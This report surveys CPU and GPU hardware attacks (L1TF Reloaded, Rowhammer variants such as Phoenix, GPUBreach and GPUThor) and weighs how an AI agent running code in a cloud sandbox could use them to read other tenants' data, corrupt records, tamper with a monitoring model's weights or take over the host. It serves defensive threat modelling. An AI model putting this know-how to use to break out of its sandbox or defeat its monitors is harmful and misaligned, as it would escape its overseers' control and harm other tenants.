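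The attack combined two weaknesses that seemed harmless separately. With the usual patches in place, L1TF could reveal only what was already in the core's first-level cache, and the patches kept other guests' data out of it. The second weakness, which the researchers call half-Spectre, is a common code pattern that can make a processor load the wrong data ahead of time but does not reveal it. Such a pattern in the hypervisor could bring another guest's data into the cache, where L1TF could read it. In 2020, Google tried to remove every such pattern it could find from KVM, but it missed one.

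Hertogh and colleagues assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer who fully controlled a rented virtual machine but had no inside knowledge of the host or the victim. They tested their own server, Google's N1 machines and AWS's C5 machines, all with Intel Skylake processors. The victim ran a standard web server, and the attacker's goal was to steal its private encryption key, with which anyone could impersonate the website.

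On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in an average of 14.2 hours. The time varied widely because the first stage of the search took between half an hour and three days. The leak ran at about 1 byte a second. About half of the bytes were wrong because of a defence that Google hasn't made public, so the researchers checked their results as they went along.

At 1 byte a second, copying the victim's 7.5 gigabytes of memory would take about 240 years, so the attacker has to find the few hundred bytes that matter. Locating the key took about 97% of the average run, and reading it took less than half an hour.

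To mimic a busy cloud, the researchers repeated the attack while other virtual machines put heavy loads on the memory, disks and network. All 10 attempts succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours, which is good evidence that ordinary noise would not have stopped the attack. VUSec also published a recording in which the attack lists the host's other virtual machines and the programs they were running before it reads the key.

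The researchers rented entire hosts so that no real customer's data was at risk, and they placed the victims there themselves. Google and AWS confirmed that their shared hosts use the same hardware and software. The results therefore apply to shared hosts, but the experiments did not include getting onto a particular victim's host.

The same attack leaked much less on AWS. It could read some of the host's data and detect the two victim machines, but it couldn't read their contents because AWS had already removed guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space. AWS had not aimed that defence at this particular attack, so its success is a good argument for protections that don't depend on predicting the next flaw. In their disclosure report, VUSec researchers concluded that customer data was at direct risk at Google but not at AWS.

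Google paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had given, and deployed its own form of address-space separation on the affected machines. Linux, Google and AWS adopted a patch that removes the pattern the attack used. Hertogh and colleagues say address-space separation generally has low overhead, but they don't measure the overhead of Google's version. Replacing the old chips would remove L1TF itself. At the time of the study, 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google's 20 could still run on affected processors.

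An agent in a microVM might not have had enough time for this attack, which took 14.2 hours on average. AWS's default session lasts eight hours, although a lucky run could have finished sooner than the average. The attack also required control of the guest's kernel, so an agent in a container inside a virtual machine would have had to break out of the container first.

The table compares what an agent in a microVM could gain from each attack on a vulnerable machine. The first two demonstrations did not involve microVMs, so their entries in the last column are inferred from the boundary each attack crosses.

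| Attack | Boundary crossed | Leak rate in bytes per second | What the agent could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Target Reuse | Program to kernel | 8 | Its own guest's kernel |
| Interrupt Injection | Program to kernel | 5.47 | Its own guest's kernel |
| VMScape | Guest to host | 32 | The host process that manages its guest |
| L1TF Reloaded | Guest to guest | About 1 | Other customers' memory |

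The slowest attack is the most dangerous one here, because it alone reaches other customers' data.

### Why new variants keep appearing

Most patches block a known route to a secret but leave the underlying cause in place. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, from MIT and AMD, argue that fixes for Spectre version 2 are often specific to one attack and one chip design. The attacks above support this, since VMScape used a transition that earlier patches did not cover and L1TF Reloaded combined two problems that engineers had assessed separately.

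The protections can also be faulty. Intel's flush left predictions behind, and Interrupt Injection found a gap after cleaning had finished. A better flush would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Even perfect separation between tenants' predictions would not prevent every leak. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes attacks in which the misleading predictions come entirely from the victim's own side of the boundary. The attacker induces the victim to create them, so the processor has no foreign prediction to block.

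Meltdown-type flaws have also kept appearing. Hertogh and colleagues list later leaks within a core on Intel chips in 2019 and 2023 and on AMD chips in 2025. Newer hardware fixes the old flaws but may introduce new ones, so buying the latest processor is not a permanent solution.

All the version 2 attacks need the misled code to be able to reach a secret. Trujillo and colleagues propose limiting that access, and suggest two software techniques for doing so that don't depend on the details of the chip. The idea resembles the defence that worked at AWS. It seems more promising than blocking every bad prediction, though it depends on knowing where all the secrets are.

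### Hosts with the patches switched off

All four attacks in the table bypassed protections that were active at the time. A host with its protections disabled is a much easier target, because an attacker may need only a method published years ago. Linux lets administrators disable these protections at boot, and the kernel documentation describes such a setting for VMScape. Linux applies the VMScape fix on the host but not inside a guest, so a cloud customer can't make up for a provider that leaves it off.

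A company whose cluster runs only its own employees' code may reasonably switch off Spectre patches to gain speed. Once agents start to run code there that nobody has read, the extra speed is no longer worth the risk. An administrator could easily miss that the risk has changed, since the machines and their owner are still the same.

The distinction also matters for tests of AI systems. An agent that leaks data on an unpatched host has shown a real ability to use a known flaw, but this is little evidence of whether it could do the same on a patched cloud server.

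### Laboratory results and real attacks

The most common objection to this research is that the attacks aren't practical, according to the description of the WHY2025 talk *Spectre in the real world* (2025). The L1TF Reloaded researchers first presented their work in that talk. Hertogh and colleagues cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as one of the doubters. There is also no widely documented case of criminals using these flaws.

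The tests on Google Cloud partly refute this objection. The attack worked on production hardware, against a standard web server, under heavy noise and without inside information, so such leaks are not limited to quiet laboratory machines. CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* reports that the researchers consider the earlier lack of concern misguided, which seems right for cloud companies.

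The absence of known crimes is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers developed and ran L1TF Reloaded on the two clouds for several months, and neither company's monitoring detected the attack. Google had been running a system to detect certain L1TF attacks since 2018. According to Schwarzl and Pedersen, Cloudflare's monitor isolated a suspicious program only after its run had finished, which could take hours. If companies can miss attacks they know are taking place, they could also miss a criminal's. But stolen keys tend to get used, and investigators might eventually trace some of the resulting thefts to a shared host, although no widely known case has emerged that way.

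L1TF Reloaded combines L1TF with half-Spectre, an idea other researchers had described in 2019. One of them had demonstrated it using a weakness he added to the software himself, but six years passed before anyone published a complete attack on an unmodified cloud. The delay suggests that such attacks require considerable skill and patience. It also means that Google's customers were exposed for years to a danger that was publicly known in outline.

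The threat from these flaws depends on who can run code on the machine. The researchers told the WHY2025 audience that the flaws are probably not much of a threat to regular users. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers consider public clouds different because the business of a public cloud is to provide "remote code execution as a service". A company that hosts AI agents is in the same position.

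## Rowhammer faults in server memory

Rowhammer alters data, whereas Spectre-type attacks only read it. A tenant can use Rowhammer against tenants on other cores because they usually share the same memory chips.

### Why memory cells lose their charge

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away on its own, so the chip must regularly refresh every row of cells by reading each cell and restoring its charge. DDR5, the newest generation of server memory in wide use, refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

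To read a cell, the chip has to activate the whole row containing it. Each activation makes cells in neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. Normally the next refresh restores the charge, but a program can make the chip activate one row many thousands of times before then. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains that a bit changes if the charge in a neighbouring cell falls too low for the chip to sense it correctly. A later refresh doesn't repair the bit, because the chip restores whatever value it now reads. Keeping a row open for a long time has a similar effect, known as RowPress.

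Denser chips are more vulnerable because their capacitors are smaller and hold less charge, and because their rows are closer together. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) therefore predicts that the problem will get worse as manufacturers fit more data onto each chip.

Intel engineers saw Rowhammer failures in 2012, according to *Rowhammer*, an article by Cojocar and Leong (2026) on Intel's security site. The first academic study followed in 2014. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the same researchers, reports that they produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested from three major manufacturers. The oldest affected module dated from 2010.

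The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that changes a bit. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, give these published values:

| Measurements | Threshold | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 140,000 | Activations of one neighbouring row |
| 2020 | 4,800 | Activations of each of two neighbouring rows |
| Recent DDR5 studies | 5,000 to 12,000 | Activations of each of two neighbouring rows |

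The change in counting exaggerates the fall. A threshold of 4,800 for each of two rows means about 9,600 activations in total, so the threshold fell roughly 15-fold between 2014 and 2020, rather than the 29-fold obtained by comparing the raw numbers. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 proposed hardware defences, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) say the threshold fell more than 40-fold over the decade and is still falling. Taneja and Qureshi see no further fall since 2020, and cite a Microsoft paper that says the memory industry does not expect thresholds below a few thousand. The disagreement matters because the overhead of a defence often rises faster than the threshold falls.

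Even the higher DDR5 figures leave little margin against a deliberate attack. About 620,000 row activations can fit between refreshes in one bank, a section of memory that can have only one row open at a time. An attacker needs only about 2 to 4% of them, counting the activations of both neighbouring rows.

Ordinary programs rarely activate a row nearly often enough to flip bits. In Taneja and Qureshi's simulations of 22 demanding programs, no row received more than 312 activations between refreshes, and the Microsoft paper found a maximum of 583. But *MOESI-prime* reports that standard benchmarks hammered memory on a major cloud provider's production machines because of how certain Intel systems keep their caches consistent. A provider that monitors for Rowhammer therefore can't assume that every heavily activated row indicates an attack.

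### How one changed bit can defeat isolation

When a program or virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in page tables, which record where the data is physically stored and who may read or write it. The hypervisor keeps its own set of these tables to confine each guest to its own memory, and it has to store them in DRAM too.

Suppose an entry in the hypervisor's tables assigns physical page 1,000 to the agent's guest. Flipping a single bit of that number could change it to 1,016. If page 1,016 belongs to the payment service, the processor will let the agent read and write the service's data, because the table now assigns that page to the agent's guest. If page 1,016 contains another page table, the agent could rewrite that table and give itself access to the whole host.

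Most bit flips are of little use to an attacker, because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip and the attacker needs one of them to hold valuable data. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025) compromised a hypervisor with a Rowhammer attack called HyperHammer, on a very specific system configuration. They describe the attack as more of a proof of concept than an immediate threat. But they conclude that a determined attacker with enough engineering effort might take over a hypervisor completely, so virtualization doesn't fully protect the hypervisor.

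Changing data does a different kind of harm from reading it. If the agent reads the payment service's signing key, the service keeps working and its records stay correct, and the owner can replace the key if someone notices the theft. If the agent changes a payment record, a new key doesn't help, and the wrong record may already have reached the backups. Corruption can also damage an AI system's model. Kim and colleagues cite several attacks in which a few changed bits compromised an entire machine-learning model.

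Rowhammer can also reveal data without changing the victim's memory. Whether a cell loses its charge depends partly on the data in nearby rows, so an attacker can infer what a neighbour has stored from changes in its own memory. Taneja and Qureshi cite RAMBleed, a 2020 attack of this type.

### Faster refresh and target row refresh

Computer makers first responded by refreshing memory more often. This gives an attacker less time between refreshes, but it uses more power and delays programs' access to memory. It also can't rule out the fault at today's thresholds, because tripling the refresh rate would still leave time for about 200,000 activations, many times more than DDR5 modules can withstand.

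Memory makers then added target row refresh (TRR) to their chips. TRR detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It slows the computer very little and requires no changes to the processor or software, but its counters can track only a few rows at a time. The TRRespass attack exploited this limit in 2020, and Blacksmith later produced more effective attacks.

Memory makers keep the details of TRR secret, but neither attack required them. Taneja and Qureshi explain that both used automated searches to find memory activity that TRR did not handle. The secrecy has mainly made it harder for customers to check the defence. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Stop! Hammer Time*, criticise vendors for revealing so little while claiming that their chips prevent Rowhammer. Cojocar and Leong warn that outsiders struggle to validate a defence built entirely into the memory.

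Intel has also put a version of TRR in the memory controller, the part of the processor that manages DRAM. But the controller may not have accurate information about which rows are physically next to each other, because memory makers rearrange rows inside the chip and substitute spare rows for defective ones. If the controller refreshes the wrong row, the victim row remains exposed. Intel runs its own tests and works with memory makers to get more accurate information.

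ZenHammer, a 2024 attack, extended this research to machines with AMD's Zen processors. AMD replied that vulnerability varies with the memory device, its vendor and the system's settings. It recommended measures including error-correcting memory and more frequent memory refresh.

### What error correction can and cannot fix

Error-correcting code (ECC) works on the data after a bit has changed. A common server code stores each 64-bit word in 72 bits. Each of the 8 extra check bits records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the word, the memory controller repeats the 8 checks and identifies any that fail.

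Each of the 72 bits affects a different combination of checks, so if one bit is wrong, the controller can identify it from the checks that fail and correct it. In a widely used version of the code, each bit also affects an odd number of checks, so two wrong bits always cause an even number of failures. The controller can then detect the error but cannot determine which two bits to correct.

Three wrong bits, like one, cause an odd number of checks to fail, so they can look exactly like a single error. There are 128 ways for an odd number of the eight checks to fail, and 72 of them indicate a single wrong bit. If three-bit errors were spread evenly over the 128, about 56% would match one of those 72. The controller would then flip a fourth bit that had been right and pass on a word with four errors as if it were sound.

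| Wrong bits in the word | Failed checks | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An odd number | Corrects the bit |
| 2 | An even number, never zero | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 3 | An odd number | Reports an error, or changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction |
| 4 | An even number, possibly zero | Reports an error, or notices nothing |

This is good enough for natural errors. Suppose each bit independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. There are 59,640 ways to choose three bits out of 72, so the chance of exactly three errors in a word is about 59,640 × (10⁻⁹)³, or 6 × 10⁻²³, which designers can safely ignore.

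Rowhammer errors are neither rare nor independent. An attacker causes them on purpose, can keep trying, and disturbs all the cells in a row at once. Suppose a word contains three weak cells, each of which changes in 10% of attempts. Even if the three behave independently, all of them will change in one attempt out of 1,000. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

ECC still provides a useful warning. In the same example, exactly two bits would change in 2.7% of attempts, so the controller would report 27 uncorrectable errors for every three-bit error. It would correct single-bit errors even more often. An operator who investigates such reports has a good chance of noticing the attack. However, an uncorrectable error can crash the machine for everyone using it.

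Published attacks have still bypassed ECC. Cojocar and Leong cite ECCploit, on the older DDR3 memory, and ECC.fail, on DDR4, and say both worked under specific conditions. Kim and colleagues say Rowhammer can cause so many errors in a short time that even a stronger code may fail. In an early statement on Rowhammer, Microsoft said its Azure servers were unaffected, and it relied on ECC backed by monitoring and alerts. It has since added a dedicated defence to its own processor, which suggests it no longer considers ECC sufficient.

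DDR5 chips also have their own error-correcting code, called on-die ECC, which corrects some errors before the data leaves the chip. Memory makers introduced it mainly because dense chips produce more errors in normal use. However, it also hides some errors that might have warned the operator of an attack.

### Phoenix

DDR5 at first seemed to resist Rowhammer quite well. In *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google examined the chips' undocumented defences and traced this resistance to new versions of TRR, which left far fewer gaps than those in DDR4. They built an attack around the remaining gaps and announced it in September 2025.

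The researchers tested 15 DDR5 modules from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and flipped bits in all of them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the modules date from 2021 to 2024 and that the fastest full attack took 109 seconds to gain administrator rights on a computer with default settings. According to SC Media, 73% of the modules (11) were vulnerable to an attack on a login key belonging to another virtual machine on the same host, and 33% (5) to an attack on the program that grants administrator rights.

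The attack on the login key is the one that would threaten the payment service, because changing the stored key defeats the login check. The official vulnerability record by NCSC.ch, *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), similarly rates Phoenix as a serious direct threat to the integrity of data but no direct threat to its confidentiality. It also warns of serious effects on other systems, including loss of confidentiality, since an attacker who gains control can then read whatever it likes.

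An update cannot fix the affected chips, so they will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. The researchers recommended tripling the refresh rate, which stopped Phoenix on their test machines. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that this causes a slowdown of 8.4%. The researchers had warned the affected companies in June 2025, and AMD issued firmware updates for personal computers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers had not been able to verify that AMD's fix worked when they published.

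The results don't show how well Phoenix would work in a data centre. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the test machine as a standard desktop with a recent AMD processor, and notes that servers have ECC in the memory controller switched on by default. A desktop experiment can't support the claim by Tom's Hardware that ECC wouldn't help. The tests also covered memory from only one maker, and Google said it was still investigating other configurations.

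*FlippyRAM*, a much broader study by Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues, gives an idea of how often Rowhammer works outside the laboratory. They distributed a test program online and on USB sticks, and collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 systems between December 2024 and June 2025. The program changed bits in 126 of these tests (12.5%). In most of the others, it failed earlier because it couldn't determine how the computer arranges its memory. Of the 453 tests that got past that stage, 28% showed changed bits.

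Heckel and colleagues conclude that automated attacks work on fewer systems than laboratory tests had indicated, but on enough to interest criminals. But a cloud company buys the same hardware in large numbers, so an attack that works on one of its hosts may work on thousands. The risk to a particular company could therefore be much higher or lower than 12.5%.

### Refresh management and per-row counting

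Newer memory standards include refresh management, in which the memory controller gives the chip extra time for refreshes when memory activity is high, and the chip decides which rows to refresh. This doesn't solve TRR's main problem, because the chip may still have too few counters to identify the rows at risk. The DDR5 systems that Marazzi and colleagues studied didn't use refresh management commands.

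Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter, which goes up by one each time the chip activates the row, so an attacker can't exhaust the chip's counters by using too many rows. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses normal traffic while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added PRAC to DDR5 in April 2024 and included it in the standard for LPDDR6, a new generation of low-power memory, in July 2025.

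PRAC is the most convincing defence inside the memory so far, because it counts each row's activations exactly instead of guessing which rows are dangerous. *Loaded Dice* (2026) cites designs that would remain secure even if the threshold fell below 100. But the chip has to read and rewrite a counter every time it closes a row. *PVAC* (2026) explains that this lengthens the wait before the next row can open. In Taneja and Qureshi's simulations, PRAC slowed programs by 8.4% on average even without an attack, the same slowdown that tripling the refresh rate caused in the Phoenix tests.

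The alerts also affect other tenants. *Loaded Dice* reports that each refresh command after an alert stalls a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, so an attacker could trigger alerts deliberately to slow other tenants down. Even if PRAC prevents the attacker from changing their data, the attacker may be able to learn about that data by timing the stalls. Kim and colleagues warn that a Rowhammer defence can create a timing side channel, and in 2025 other researchers demonstrated one that used PRAC's alerts.

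Few servers benefit from PRAC yet. Google wrote in its account of Phoenix that current DDR5 systems did not support PRAC. In July 2026, Cojocar and Leong described it as an optional DDR5 feature that needs support from both the chip and the controller. Cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so Taneja and Qureshi expect today's vulnerable DDR5 modules to remain in service for perhaps another decade.

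### Microsoft's defence in the memory controller

A company that designs its own processors can protect old memory modules by putting a defence in the memory controller. Microsoft did this in its Azure Cobalt 200 processor, which *Building the cloud foundation for Agentic AI* (Nori, 2026) promotes for running AI agents. According to Taneja and Qureshi, the defence, Sigries, normally tracks the most heavily used rows with a small set of counters. If a program uses too many rows for the counters to track, Sigries switches to picking rows at random and refreshing their neighbours. Ordinary programs never trigger the switch and don't slow down.

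Taneja and Qureshi argue that switching between the methods is insecure, although they accept that each is secure on its own. Each method assumes that a row starts with no activations since its neighbours were last refreshed, but after a switch it may already have hundreds. Microsoft had allowed for this when Sigries changes to random selection, but considered the change back safe. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that an attacker exploiting the switches could break the defence in about one second on average, whereas random selection alone would last 13 years.

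This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that anyone can change bits on a Cobalt 200. Microsoft hasn't published its settings, so Taneja and Qureshi estimated them, and they did not try the attack on a deployed system. They count the defence as having failed if a row passes 3,000 activations without a refresh of its neighbours, although recent DDR5 modules withstand at least 5,000. The memory's own TRR would also still be working. They point out that a Cobalt 200 is at worst as secure as the many servers whose processors have no such defence. They told Microsoft's team about the problem in July 2026 and have proposed a replacement that they calculate would be secure, with less storage and no slowdown for ordinary programs.

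### Separate memory regions for each tenant

A hypervisor can make sure that a tenant's activity disturbs only the tenant's own memory, without having to prevent every bit flip. The simplest way is to leave unused guard rows between tenants, so that any errors fall in rows that hold no data. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) notes that an early system, ZebRAM, alternated guard rows with data rows, which left at least half of the memory unused.

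*Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this waste by using divisions that already exist inside the chips. A bank consists of blocks of rows called subarrays, and activity in one subarray doesn't disturb the rows in another. Siloz is a hypervisor that gives each virtual machine, and the host, separate groups of subarrays. It also protects the page tables that confine each guest, because a changed bit there could let a guest access memory outside its region. In tests with cloud workloads and standard benchmarks, average performance stayed within 0.5% of an ordinary Linux hypervisor's.

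On such a host, the agent could hammer its own memory for eight hours without changing the payment service's records, even if someone discovered a new way around TRR or thresholds fell further. Like the address-space separation that protected AWS's customers from L1TF Reloaded, Siloz doesn't depend on predicting the next attack. However, Siloz requires knowing where the boundaries inside the chips are, and memory makers don't publish much about their chips' layout.

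Such regions suit a few large virtual machines better than thousands of small sandboxes, which may each need only a little memory. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits* proposes Citadel, a system that handles thousands of separate tenants by combining flexible regions with guard rows, with an average memory overhead of 7.4%.

Neither design separates programs within the same virtual machine. If a company runs several agents in containers inside one virtual machine, the agents share a memory region, and one could still change another's data or attack the guest's kernel. Each agent would need its own virtual machine to be protected from the others. Siloz also separates only the processor's main memory, but an AI server keeps much of its data in GPU memory, where researchers have since produced Rowhammer faults too.

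## Rowhammer faults in GPU memory

A graphics processor (GPU) has its own DRAM, separate from the computer's main memory. AI models run mostly on GPUs, so this memory holds their weights and the data they are working on. As in server memory, repeatedly accessing one row can drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows. Researchers first flipped bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card in 2025, after more than ten years of research on Rowhammer.

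GPUs mainly use two kinds of memory, GDDR and HBM. Gaming cards, workstation cards and some server cards have GDDR. Most data-centre AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, have HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips. All the published attacks described below changed bits in GDDR6, which is older than the GDDR7 on the newest cards.

### Why GPU memory looked safer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes several obstacles to Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. An attacker has to know which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, but Nvidia keeps that layout secret, and even privileged software cannot see physical addresses on its GPUs. Reading GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, up to four times as long as on a CPU. The card studied refreshes every row within 22 milliseconds, compared with 32 for DDR5, so an attacker has less time to disturb a row. The memory chips also contain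 undocumented defences similar to the TRR in server memory.

Research was expensive too. Manufacturers solder the memory onto the graphics card, so testing a different chip means buying another card, which Lin and colleagues note on the attack's website can cost thousands of dollars. Researchers also had open test equipment for ordinary memory modules but not for GDDR6. Because secrecy and cost made GPU memory hard to study, the lack of published attacks was weak evidence that it was safe.

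### GPUHammer and damaged models

The three University of Toronto researchers attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four memory banks and flipped eight bits, at least one in each bank. The threshold for bit flips was about 12,000 row activations, close to published values for DDR4.

Changing one bit was enough to ruin an AI model. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and five for the exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can swamp the others.

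The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. Changing a single bit reduced each model's accuracy from as high as about 80% to below 1%. These models are old and small by current standards, so the result doesn't show that one random error would ruin a large language model. An operator would also soon notice a model that got nearly everything wrong.

An attacker who can choose which bits to change could do subtler damage. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites *PrisonBreak*, a study in which changing at most 25 targeted bits made language models ignore their safety training. If a company uses one model to monitor an agent and both can use the same GPU, the monitor's weights would be an obvious target.

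GPUHammer assumes that attacker and victim take turns on one GPU while both keep data in its memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's permission to run programs on the GPU. It also assumes that the owner has switched off ECC. ECC would have stopped the attack because all eight bit flips were single-bit errors. GPUHammer reports no bit flips on an RTX 3080, which has GDDR memory, or on an A100, which has HBM.

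### From the GPU to the whole machine

Three attacks announced in April 2026 went further and took over the host. All three targeted the GPU's page tables, which Nvidia's GPUs keep in their own memory. A changed bit in the tables can therefore give one program access to another's data, as with a hypervisor's tables in server memory.

Control of the GPU's page tables also threatens the host, because a GPU can read and write the host's main memory without going through the processor. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of host memory each device can reach. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes it as an effective defence against most direct memory access attacks.

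GDDRHammer and GeForge, which came from separate research teams, both need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The post quotes Andrew Kwong, a GDDRHammer researcher, as saying that the attack gives read and write access to all of the processor's memory and so completely compromises the machine.

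Both attacks worked on the RTX A6000. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge changed 202 bits on that card and 1,171 on the consumer RTX 3060. GeForge requires the IOMMU to be disabled, but the article misleadingly says that it works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled.

GPUBreach, also from Toronto, took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU can block a GPU from memory it doesn't need, but Nvidia's driver, which runs with high privileges on the host, has to share some memory with the card. The driver trusted data in this shared memory that the GPU could change, and bugs in how it handled that data let the attacker into the kernel. Turning on the IOMMU is still worthwhile because it blocks the two simpler attacks.

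GPUBreach also stole secret keys from Nvidia's cuPQC, a library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. A change to one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's math library, cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights remain correct, so checking them would not reveal the cause.

An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can read a large model's weights at ordinary memory speed, whereas a slow timing channel would take too long to leak them. The attacker would still have to get the copy out of the data centre, which network controls are meant to prevent.

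The researchers told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025 and later informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a $600 reward, compared with more than $150,000 for L1TF Reloaded, presumably because it considered GPUBreach much less of a threat to its own cloud.

### Who is in a position to attack

GPUBreach assumes only an ordinary user who can run GPU programs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* instead says that the April attacks need "full system access" to run code, a requirement that would make them fairly pointless. The victim can be another user in a container on the same host, or the host itself when nobody else is using it. GPUBreach also assumes that ECC is off, and the researchers found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards that way by default.

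An agent's language model usually runs on a GPU, but the agent doesn't choose which programs run on that GPU. A coding agent whose sandbox has no GPU can't carry out these attacks, but an agent that trains models or runs scientific simulations may well be able to run its own code on one.

How much an agent could gain from an attack also depends on its sandbox. GPUBreach focuses on GPUs attached directly to the host, as in a workstation or a cluster of containers. An agent in a container on such a machine could take over the whole machine. If the agent had a microVM and a whole GPU to itself, the same attack would presumably give it control of only the guest kernel, and it would still have to get past the hypervisor. The paper does not cover virtual GPUs or MIG, Nvidia's system for dividing a GPU into partitions.

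### GPUThor produces many more errors

Until August 2026, the standard defense against all of these attacks was to turn on ECC. GPU attacks changed so few bits that two errors rarely fell in the same protected block of data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) removed this safety margin by changing far more bits on the same kind of hardware.

Tests with ECC off ran for 24 hours on each of four banks on four Nvidia workstation cards. The rates ranged from about 72,000 changed bits per gigabyte on the RTX A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. The worst published rate for DDR4 server memory is about 550,000, so GPU memory no longer looks much more robust than server memory.

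The paper reports 500 to 23,500 times as many changed bits as earlier attacks, but those figures compare its results on an A5000 with older results on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor changed about 150 times as many bits as GDDRHammer, an increase that took less than a year. The table gives the published A6000 rates that Lin and colleagues compiled.

| Attack | Changed bits per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | Most serious result |
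|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not involved | Ruined AI models |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Host takeover |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | Host takeover |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | Host takeover |
| GPUThor | 114,488 (with ECC off) | On | On in one version, off in another | Host takeover |

More errors also make an attack much faster. With ECC off, an attack on the GPU's page tables took about a minute on each of the four cards. The older GPUHammer method took 7 minutes on the A5000 and almost 22 hours on the A6000. An agent with an eight-hour session might have failed on an A6000 in 2025, but would have plenty of time with the newer method.

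### What GPUThor achieved with ECC on

Press reports disagree about how effective the GPUThor attack is. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gained full administrator rights on the host from each of the four cards with ECC enabled. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and says that compromising a server this way is largely theoretical.

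The paper demonstrates a takeover with ECC on only for the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let the researchers enable ECC, so no experiment supports The Next Web's claim about them. The A5000 may well be more vulnerable than the A6000, since it produced 306 of the 387 double errors and both triple errors in the tests with ECC off, but confirming this would require testing with ECC on.

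Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code. The researchers infer that it works much like the code common in servers but with half the proportion of check bits, one byte for every 16 bytes of data. In four banks of the A6000, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one three-bit error that the card reported as corrected while passing on wrong data.

That single silent error, combined with the weaknesses GPUBreach had found, was enough to take over the host with the IOMMU on. The attacker could also use detected errors, because the card kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. In that time, 26 of the 94 errors could lead to a takeover if the IOMMU was off.

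The takeover worked, and its final stage took less than two minutes, so Root is too dismissive. However, the preparation took about four days on a card that the researchers owned and did not share. An agent would need to keep the same card for that long, because the weak cells differ from card to card. Limiting the agent to short sessions, each on a different card, would make the attack considerably harder.

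It is also hard to estimate how common silent errors are from a single one. By the paper's figures, the four banks contain about half a gigabyte, or 1% of the card's memory, so one silent error there might mean dozens on the whole card.

Crashing a card is much easier than taking over its host. On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers could cause an uncorrectable error about once an hour. On these cards, each such error stops every program and requires a reset. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as another study found in practice, they calculate that repeated crashes would keep the card out of use for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself eligible for replacement as a defective unit.

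Newer server GPUs, starting with the A100, can confine some of this damage to the program that caused the error. This led to a second confusion, about whether GPUThor breaks the A100. Lin and colleagues argue that the A100 still relies on the same general kind of ECC, so silent triple errors would permit a takeover. The Next Web repeats this argument, but it is an inference, not a test result. An attacker would first have to cause such errors in the A100's HBM memory, where nobody has reported flipping even one bit.

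### Nvidia's advice and its cost

In its first notice, in July 2025, Nvidia urged customers to turn on system-level ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that this advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta to Blackwell generations. Nvidia also said that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and the system's settings, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD had said much the same about its processors.

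On an A6000, ECC slows AI models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory, which is 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. This is a considerable expense for a company that rents out thousands of cards, which explains why some providers leave ECC off. The saving is still not worth the risk, because an attack on a card without ECC takes about a minute.

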